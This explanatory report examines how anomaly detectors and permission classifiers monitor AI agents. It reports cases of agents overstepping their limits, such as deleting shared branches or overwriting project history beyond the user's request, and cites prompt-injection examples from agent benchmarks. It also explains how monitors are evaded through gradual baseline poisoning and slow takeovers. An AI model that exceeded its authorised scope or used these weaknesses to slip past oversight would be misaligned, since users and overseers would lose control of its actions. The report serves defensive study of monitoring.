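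Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five established drift detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real. They mislabelled 5% to 25% of the records in the first kind of attack and inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each in the second. The new detector ranked first on every stream under both kinds of attack. Even with 25% of the labels wrong, the classifier using it showed no sharp drop in accuracy. Under the second kind of attack, the classifiers using the older detectors eventually did worse than random guessing.

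The size of the advantage is harder to judge because the paper's formula for robustness defines a loss, so lower should be better, but its tables treat higher scores as better. The accuracy results don't have this problem and support the same ranking. Tests with parts of the detector switched off also suggest that both additions matter. Reducing the influence of extreme points helped more against separate false records, and the noise model helped more against false patterns.

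The detector can separate the two kinds of drift because the researchers assume that valid drift becomes more common over time, while adversarial data is usually a small share of the stream and may come in bursts. Their tests fit these assumptions. Even 100 false patterns contain only 25,000 records, and the smallest stream has a million, so the attacker supplied at most 2.5% of the data.

A patient attacker with a stolen identity doesn't fit these assumptions. In the invoicing example, the thief's activity grows steadily for weeks and becomes most of the account's traffic, as the researchers expect valid drift to do. Legitimate work can also look adversarial. At the end of each quarter, the finance team may have the agent run a few hundred unusual calls over three days and then stop. Because this is a small, periodic burst, a monitor based on these assumptions might not learn from it.

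The detector also needs labels, which are the correct answers, for at least some of the records. It still ranked first when only 5% to 30% of the records had them. For an agent, the useful label would be whether somebody authorised the call. An analyst could get this label for a sample of calls by asking the team, but would then be relying mostly on the team's answers, not the detector, to tell growth from attack.

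### Later work on poisoned detectors

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that neural networks monitoring industrial control systems were more robust to poisoning than detectors in other fields. One likely reason is that physical processes limit what an attacker can pass off as normal. For example, the water level in a tank has to agree with the flow through its pumps, whatever the recent data shows. Few such laws constrain an office agent, but an accounting rule could play a similar role, such as requiring every payment to match an approved invoice.

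Paracha (2026) developed a method that cleans a classifier's training data to remove poisoned examples, then trains the classifier on deliberately difficult ones. Accuracy stayed above 90% against three poisoning attacks. The method suits a classifier with a labelled training set better than a baseline that updates itself, because the baseline has no correct answers to check new data against.

### Limiting how far the baseline can move

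The simplest protection is to keep a frozen reference, a copy of the baseline from a period that somebody has reviewed. The live baseline can keep learning, but only within a set distance of the copy. If it reaches that distance, it stops learning and triggers a review. Unlike Kloft and Laskov's limit, this one holds no matter what share of the data the attacker supplies.

Suppose the frozen average is 200 calls a day and the live average may rise by at most 30%, to 260. An agent whose calls grow by 5% a week would reach this limit in the eighth week. With the rolling baseline alone, the same growth could continue indefinitely without an alert.

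Comparing agents with a frozen reference creates work for honest teams. If each review resets the reference, an agent that keeps growing at this rate needs a review every five or six weeks, or about ten a year. A company with 200 such agents would have nearly eight reviews every working day. A wider limit would reduce the work but let an attacker change an agent's behaviour more without triggering a review. If a thief was already using the account when the reference was recorded, the frozen copy also includes the thief's behaviour as normal.

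### Pooling similar agents

A baseline that many agents share reduces the attacker's share of the data. With 500 invoicing agents and one stolen identity, $v$ is 0.002 if each agent contributes one point a day, and the limit is about 0.002 radii. Equal weighting matters because, if the monitor learned from individual calls and the attacker made 50 times as many as a normal agent, the attacker's share would rise to 9% and the limit to 0.1 radii.

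A shared baseline is harder to move, but it may also be wider. Suppose an average agent makes 200 calls a day. Each agent's daily count has a standard deviation of 20, but the agents differ enough that the standard deviation across all of them is 60. At three standard deviations, the limit for the average agent is 380 calls a day instead of 260, so a thief could nearly double its activity without having to shift the baseline. A company can avoid some of this by pooling the changes in agents' activity rather than the levels. If the end of the quarter raises every invoicing agent's activity by a third, the monitor can allow for that and still flag an agent whose activity tripled. It would also flag an agent whose activity tripled because its team had just given it a new duty.

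Pooling assumes that the intruder controls few of the agents. One theft at Salesloft exposed the tokens of hundreds of organisations, and a shared baseline would offer little protection if the attacker had used most of those tokens heavily. F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* discusses a system in which each computer builds its own model of normal activity and a central service merges them. Among other defences, it proposes detecting poisoned local models and discarding them before merging. This protects the shared baseline, but a legitimate model may also look poisoned if its team is the first to give an agent a new kind of work.

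### Waiting for an approved change

A company can also stop the baseline from learning new kinds of behaviour until somebody approves them. Kloft and Laskov suggest a modest version, in which the detector stores new data, for example for 24 hours, and checks its false-alarm rate before learning from it. For an agent, the monitor could hold the new data until it finds a matching change record and the person named in that record confirms the request.

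The approval should cover only the change it describes. Suppose the finance team gives the invoicing agent a mailbox in week three, while a thief is already reading the supplier register. If the monitor relearns everything from that week after the approval, it will treat the thief's activity as normal too. It should add only the mailbox to the baseline and keep flagging reads of the register.

Small, ordinary changes in volume happen too often for someone to approve each one, so the monitor still has to learn them by itself. A frozen reference can limit how far these changes add up. New systems, new kinds of data and new permissions are rarer and easier to describe in a request, so they are better candidates for approval.

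Of the three arrangements, only this one uses evidence about who wanted the change, but it is only as reliable as the record and the attention of the person who approves the change. The monitor should therefore keep earlier versions of the baseline and the data behind each update. If the finance team later discovers that it never asked for access to the payment platform, the company can restore the baseline from before that approval and check everything the agent has done since against it.

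## A 2026 test of detectors on rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

In the poisoning experiments, attackers tried to change what detectors for networks and websites had learned. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for AI agents and found that they can fail without such interference, simply because attacks are rare or the agents have started using new tools. Both conditions are likely in a company whose agents are growing.

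The researchers first audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that search agents' traces for signs of compromise or other anomalies. In the test sets that also contained normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, probably far more than a security team would find in its own logs. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six never tested the detector on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review, but newer work has the same imbalance. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) reports results from 10,439 attacked runs and only 97 without an attack.

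### The traces and the detectors

Abbasi and colleagues used two public collections of traces. The first comes from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) and contains 12,536 traces of 3 to 11 steps, written by a language model. In 5,536 of them, the agent follows an injected instruction. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns a fake policy containing an instruction to send sensitive information to an outside address, and the agent registers that address as a beneficiary.

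Another 4,000 traces show ordinary work, and in 1,500 the agent reads an injected instruction and refuses to follow it. The remaining 1,500, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain call hard negatives, are legitimate but look suspicious. In one, an email asks the reader to forward a document to the company's own audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment. Hard negatives are the traces most relevant to role expansion, because a new duty can also look odd until people are used to it. They are difficult even for a language model. One that reviewed the finished traces rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, citing suspicious content.

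*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs real models in simulated versions of an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. It combines 97 user tasks with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. A program then checks the state of the simulated system to decide whether the attacker's goal was met, so the result doesn't depend on a second language model that the attack might also fool. Abbasi and colleagues took recordings of five models from this benchmark and kept 2,294 compromised and 392 harmless traces for their main test.

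The simplest detectors use logistic regression, which scores a trace by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. The behavioural model uses ten features that don't name any tool, such as the number of calls and the share of them that seem to write or send something. The combined model adds a count of the agent's calls to each known tool. The sequence model, a small neural network, takes the tool names in order as input, along with the same ten features.

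Two more detectors read the text the tools returned, including any injected instruction. One, the text model, scores words and pairs of words. The other, the embedding model, copies the design of a published detector and turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge each action.

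Each trained detector used a fixed alarm threshold, set at the level that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data. Each detector scored a session once, after the session had ended.

### Precision at a low attack rate

At a given threshold, a detector has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks it flags, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sessions it flags. Suppose a company has $N$ sessions and a share $\pi$ of them are attacks, so $\pi$ is the base rate. The detector flags $\text{TPR} \times \pi N$ attacks and $\text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)N$ harmless sessions. Precision is the number of flagged attacks divided by all flagged sessions, and $N$ cancels out:

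$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

On AgentDrift's test traces, the combined model caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, 1,000 sessions include 20 attacks and 980 harmless sessions. The model would flag about 15.4 attacks and 188 harmless sessions, so its precision would be 15.4 / 203.6, or 0.076. Analysts would have to review 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would fall to 0.004, or about 250 false alerts for every true one.

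Half of the test traces were attacks. At that ratio, the same error rates give a precision of 0.80, so precision calculated directly from the test set would make the model look very useful.

The formula also gives the false-positive rate a company would need for half its alerts to be real, which is $\text{TPR} \times \pi/(1-\pi)$. For the combined model at a 2% attack rate, that is about 1.6%, a twelfth of its actual false-positive rate. At a 0.1% attack rate, it is less than 0.08%. Even 0.1% may be too high an estimate for ordinary agent sessions, since Fishbein found that only 0.02% of AI-related alerts were real attacks, and alerts should contain a higher proportion of attacks than unfiltered sessions do.

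An alert from the combined model is therefore fairly weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.771 / 0.192, or about 4, slightly less than the 4.75 assumed for the invoicing agent's missing change record.

### What AUROC leaves out

The combined model has an AUROC of 0.879, which sounds much better than a precision of 0.076. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

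The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. Each rate is calculated within its own class, so AUROC stays the same whether attacks make up half the sessions or one in a thousand, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* uses AUROC as the main measure because it doesn't require choosing a threshold for monitors that score on different scales.

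With an AUROC of 0.879, an average of 119 out of 980 harmless sessions score higher than a randomly chosen attack. An analyst who starts with the highest score would have to review many harmless sessions before reaching a typical attack.

The results for the trained detectors on AgentDrift were:

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
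| Behavioural model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Text model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 |

The sequence model's AUROC is only 0.057 higher than the combined model's, but its precision is three times as high, mainly because it flags few harmless sessions. The text model's perfect precision is an artefact of how the traces were written, as its results on AgentDojo show.

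The argument that rare attacks lead to mostly false alerts long predates AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to computer security, starting from a medical example. If a test is right for 99% of both sick and healthy people, but only one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

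Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. At a rate of one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. A later version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

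Abbasi and colleagues add that precision depends on the kind of harmless sessions the detector sees. The combined model flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary sessions but 38.7% of its hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A company that gives its agents unusual new duties could therefore see precision fall even if the detector and the number of attacks stayed the same.

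### What happened when tools became unfamiliar

The most useful part of the study for role expansion concerns tool coverage, the share of an agent's calls that go to tools the detector saw in training. Giving an agent a mailbox or a payment platform lowers this share.

To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools when they tested the detectors. The sessions were otherwise unchanged, so any increase in false alarms came only from the tools being unfamiliar.

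| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Harmless sessions flagged, all tools known | Harmless sessions flagged, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence model raised the fewest false alarms of the three detectors when all the tools were familiar, but the most when none were. Among 980 harmless sessions, it would flag 44 in the first case and 722 in the second. If 2% of all sessions were attacks, fewer than 3% of the sessions it flagged in the second case would be attacks, even if it caught every one.

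Much of the loss in performance occurs before all the tools are new. When about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools, the combined model no longer outperformed the behavioural model, and the sequence model no longer outperformed the combined one. If each permission corresponds to one tool and the invoicing agent uses all its tools equally often, the tool coverage of a detector trained on the agent's first week would fall to 60% in week three, 43% in week five and 33% in week eight.

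This is the closest available measurement of how role expansion affects a detector, but it is partial. Hiding a name doesn't change the agent's behaviour, while a real new duty could also change the number of steps or the share of calls that send something. The harmless sessions flagged in the test were also no different from before, so real growth might cause more false alarms than the table shows.

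When the researchers tested the detectors on 35 tasks that were missing from the training data but used familiar tools, they found no clear change in AUROC. An invoicing agent that starts handling a second type of invoice in the same ledger may therefore be much easier to monitor than one that does its old job through a new payment platform. A company can often predict whether it is about to give an agent new tasks or new tools, and check the detector before it grants the new access.

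### Why new tools raised false alarms, and how to prevent it

The detectors accidentally treated unfamiliar tools as evidence of an attack. No training trace contained an unfamiliar tool, so the training data gave them no basis for this.

The combined model counts calls to each known tool, so a session that uses only unfamiliar tools has zero for every count, which no training session had. The model still applies its learned weights, which associate some known tools with harmless work, so the absence of those tools raises its estimated odds of an attack. In tests that removed an entire field of work, such as medicine or coding, from the training data, this effect alone multiplied those odds by between 5.2 and 6.7 compared with an average training session.

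The sequence model replaces every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder. The placeholder never occurred in training, so its value was arbitrary rather than learned, and this was enough to push harmless sessions' scores far above their usual level.

The remedy is to hide some tool names during training as well, a form of dropout. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the sequence model with a 20% chance that the placeholder would replace each tool name, so the model had to learn to judge sessions in which it didn't recognise every tool. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many tools were unfamiliar, instead of rising to 73.7%. Its AUROC with all tools known was 0.943, about the same as before.

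The retrained model still has less information about an unfamiliar tool than a familiar one. With no known tools, its AUROC was 0.794, well above the original's 0.674 but below the 0.830 of the behavioural model, which ignores tool names. For the combined model, the researchers added a second copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero. The combined model then ranked sessions in unfamiliar fields almost exactly as the behavioural model did. Dropout therefore stops a new tool from counting as evidence of an attack, but the detector still can't determine whether the agent should be using that tool.

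It also doesn't fix every problem with thresholds. The embedding model has no untrained placeholder, because it processes a tool's name as ordinary text, but its false-positive rate still rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three unfamiliar fields. In the other two, it raised too few alarms, catching only 62% of the attacks in email and 34.5% in banking.

A security team could respond by adjusting the threshold until the detector flags its usual share of sessions. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new field. The combined model's average false-positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%, which is still high. The sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks at an assumed attack rate of 2%. A better option is to have someone label a sample of recent sessions from the agents' new work and use those labels to set the threshold. This is also a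 sensible way to check a commercial monitor whose vendor doesn't publish error rates.

In a similar test on AgentDojo that held out one of the four simulated environments at a time, however, the combined model didn't consistently fall behind the behavioural one. AgentDrift is an extreme case because its five fields share no tools. Any detector that relies on tool names could plausibly do worse on unfamiliar tools, but how much worse will depend on how different those tools are.

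### Trained on one benchmark, tested on another

AgentDojo was a harder test for the detectors because its tools and the way its attacks were made differed from AgentDrift's. Only 7.5% of the calls went to tools that are also in AgentDrift. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The combined model flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of compromised ones.

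The attacks in AgentDojo were detectable. When the researchers trained the same types of detectors on part of AgentDojo and tested them on different tasks from it, AUROC ranged from 0.741 to 0.996. The original detectors had learned things about one benchmark that were useless on the other.

Some of these clues were plainly accidents of how the data was made. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training traces, fewer than 5% of attacks and none of the hard negatives. In AgentDojo, nearly every compromised trace contains at least one of five fixed phrases from the attack text, and no harmless trace does. A text model can score almost perfectly from such clues without learning how a hijacked agent behaves. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had themselves warned that a simple lookup of the people and companies in a trace could classify 86% of AgentDrift's test traces correctly.

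This makes high scores within one benchmark hard to interpret. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes the detector that the embedding model copies and reports an F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught, of 0.983 on AgentDrift. The copy scored 0.973 in a similar test, but its AUROC on AgentDojo was only 0.481. The original's code was not available, so its result on AgentDojo could be different.

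AlignmentCheck did much better. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of security tools that Meta uses in production, although *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes this component as still experimental. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has it judge whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It needs no training on traces. Abbasi and colleagues ran its published prompt on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

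With the open model, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, and with the commercial one 0.934. The alerts are less impressive, because AlignmentCheck flags a session if any single action looks wrong:

| Model behind AlignmentCheck | Compromised AgentDojo sessions caught | Harmless AgentDojo sessions flagged | Precision at 2%, AgentDojo | Precision at 2%, AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
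| Open | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Commercial | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 | 0.054 |

The two models have almost the same AUROC on AgentDojo, but the commercial one would produce about two false alerts for each true one, while the open one would produce more than nine. The commercial model's precision of 0.320 is uncertain (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591) because it depends on only about 15 false alerts, or 3.8% of 392 harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, the commercial model flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions and did worse than the open one. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may be better than a company would get with its own agents.

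The approach suits growing agents because a new tool isn't suspicious if the user's request explains it. But AlignmentCheck relies on tools having meaningful names. When the researchers hid every name in AgentDrift, the open model's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765. Calling a tool "send_invoice_reminder" instead of "tool_47" would probably make this kind of monitor more accurate.

### Attackers who adapt and models that have improved

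Abbasi and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector or try to evade it. Only one of the eleven evaluations they audited tested attackers who adapt. In their own tests, much of the signal that remained without tool names came from a superficial property of the traces that an attacker can influence. The trained detectors could therefore do considerably worse against an attacker who tries to evade them than they did in these tests.

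The attacks are also somewhat dated, as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the compromised AgentDojo traces. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, repeated the benchmark's standard attack on GPT-5.2 in a small pilot, and the agent followed the injected instructions in none of 20 runs. If newer agents resist most simple injections, successful hijacks will be rarer, which lowers precision, and they may look different from the ones in the benchmark.

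### Looking for a benchmark of growth over weeks

A detector that scores finished sessions one at a time is poorly suited to an agent whose work grows over weeks. Even the sequence model, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%, would have a 99% chance of flagging an honest agent at least once in 100 sessions if its errors were independent. To use it on a long history, an analyst would have to track how the share of flagged sessions changed, which the study didn't test.

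Several other benchmarks include longer histories, but none of them labels honest growth:

- *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) spreads attacks over many sessions. One scenario hides four fragments of an attack among 24 sessions with an agent that manages software deployments. The agent's duties are fixed at the start.
- *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) pairs each drifting trace with a harmless one on a similar subject. A trace counts as harmless only if the agent pursues its original task throughout, so there is no label for an agent whose owner changed the task.
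- Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *LEGION*, simulate company logs with attacks that can last several days. They add harmless events that resemble attacks, such as late-night work and logins while travelling. The logs describe human employees, and each employee has a stable profile.

Shavit's study comes closest. It joins AgentDojo tasks into sessions of about 51 calls for 12 simulated users, each with a different mix of email, calendar, file and other work. In the "drift" attack, somebody gradually takes over a session. From 40% of the way through, the tasks come increasingly from the mix of the user least similar to the original user.

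Shavit tested a check that compares each call with a plan drawn up from the user's request. It caught 76% of the calls in ordinary hijacks with a false-positive rate of 5%, but it did no better than chance against gradual takeovers, because the person taking over makes the requests that define the task and the calls match them perfectly. Detectors that learned users' habits caught between 9% and 15% of the drifting calls at the same false-positive rate. An alert from the best of them raises the odds that a takeover is under way by a factor of only about 3.

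Even that figure assumes that honest users keep the same mix of work. If a user gradually took over a colleague's duties with their manager's approval, the tasks could be the same as in the drift attack, so a benchmark would also need a record of who approved the change to tell them apart. Shavit suggests comparing calls with a lasting description of the user's role instead of the current request, but didn't test this. That comparison could expose a thief who makes plausible requests for work outside the role.

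## Claude Code's auto mode: checking actions against the user's request

Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks whether the user's request covers an action. AlignmentCheck uses much the same standard, but auto mode applies it before the action runs and can block it. Auto mode doesn't consider what the agent did in earlier weeks. If the invoicing agent worked under such a check and the finance team asked it to chase late payers, it could send its first email that day, although a baseline would flag the new mailbox. If an agent has deleted files every Friday for a year but nobody has asked for a deletion this week, the habit doesn't justify another one.

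In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, makes most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to result from hostile content the agent has read. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions.

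### From request to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. Claude Code allows tools that only read or search, and anything the user's own narrow rules permit, without sending them to the classifier. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because developers can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Broad standing rules, such as permission to run any Python program, stop applying in auto mode because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

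The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. But without those results, the classifier can't see where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

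The classifier decides in up to two stages. The first is a quick yes or no that errs towards blocking, and an action that passes runs at once. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. This limits the kind of persistence that made Codex look like an intruder in the Sophos data.

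Anthropic illustrates scope escalation with a request to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a code project. Some branches exist only on the developer's computer, while others are on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The classifier would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the local branches. Nobody attacked the agent, but the classifier would block the same deletion by a hijacked agent, so it doesn't need to detect whether an attack occurred.

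### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026:

| Test data | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

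The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to about nine cases out of 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, because an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards.

If an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and all of them go to the classifier, a false-positive rate of 0.4% means four wrong blocks a day. After each one, the agent usually has to retry once. In one continuous session, these errors alone would use up the allowance of 20 blocks in about five days.

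If one call in 1,000 exceeds the request, the classifier blocks an average of 0.83 such calls a day, along with four harmless ones. About 17% of its blocks are therefore correct, and it misses one case of overreach roughly every six days. On these figures, a block is still strong evidence of overreach, because it multiplies the odds by 0.83 / 0.004, or about 200.

In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 26 reviewed calls has a 10% chance of at least one block. The Gusto figure could therefore occur even if every block were a mistake.

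In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic published newer results in August. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. These results are not comparable with those from the 52 real cases. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so most of the resistance comes from the models. Anthropic did not report a new false-positive rate in the August post.

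### AmPermBench and the missing rules

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on the AmPermBench benchmark and got much worse results. The benchmark contains 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files. The purpose of each request is clear, but its exact targets or limits are not. Among 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of those that were out of scope.

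One reason was that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. But even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked only 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block was no evidence of overreach.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer software. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The equivalent checker in Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. The Claude Code classifier's decisions also varied when the researchers submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions twice more. It approved 10 of them one time and 16 the other.

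These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the two tests cover different actions. Most of Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls were presumably routine, while AmPermBench consists of deletions, restarts and cancellations close to the limit of what the user wanted. The gap resembles the one between ordinary traces and hard negatives in AgentDrift. Anthropic also instructs its classifier that a vague request doesn't authorise a mass deletion, so the classifier will block some deletions that the benchmark counts as authorised.

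A larger problem is that many of the limits appeared only in the benchmark's answer key. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from experiments covered by a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that weren't in the request or in anything the tools had returned. A careful human reviewer with the same information could have made many of the same mistakes.

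The researchers then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to a particular component. They had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
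|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A block by Claude Code's classifier multiplied the odds that an action was overreach by about 46 when the scope was stated, but slightly lowered them when it was not.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rules. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, but only because the model refused to give a verdict whenever a case reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. The switch also increased the number of authorised actions wrongly blocked in other tasks from 23 to 134, out of 224.

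Two kinds of error remained once the scope was clear. The first concerned ownership. A command to cancel a job may contain only its number, so a checker that can't read earlier tool results can't determine whose job it is. Across nine models given the same test, supplying those results cut misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Anthropic withholds tool results from its checker to protect against planted instructions, which makes ownership harder to check. The second error appeared in Codex, which identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually citing their limited or reversible effects. That may be reasonable for a single action, but a series of small unauthorised actions can give an agent a role that nobody approved.

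Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, but a company that writes its own will leave things out.

### What a person's approval is worth

Companies often treat a person's approval as proof that an action was legitimate. Anthropic says users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. A high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless, but it would be more worrying if people approved dangerous commands almost as often.

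Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In 800 cases it blocked a command the tester had approved, and in six the tester refused one that auto mode allowed. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

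These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an approval. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and users in general approve about 97% of all prompts. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864 / 0.97, or 0.89. Late in a long session the ratio is about 0.98, so an analyst learns practically nothing from an approval. A refusal is more informative because it multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

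The calculation mixes testers with ordinary users, who may behave differently. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the data. A developer who recognises the name of the company's production database might be much more careful. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more attentive than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't show how people or the classifier would handle ambiguous requests like those in AmPermBench. Anthropic ran the study before making auto mode the default and had an interest in the result.

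Anthropic's data from real sessions also favour auto mode but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review them.

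Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that approval becomes routine. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while they put less effort into their comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewing finished code differs from answering permission prompts, but the study shows the effect in real work.

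Even an attentive user may not know what approving a prompt authorises. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. Of the 290 reports in that study, 80 involved users who had let the agent run without prompts and 31 involved uninformative prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as proof that a user wants the same decision in future. A monitor that added every approved action to its baseline would make this mistake, and inattentive users would add the most to that baseline.

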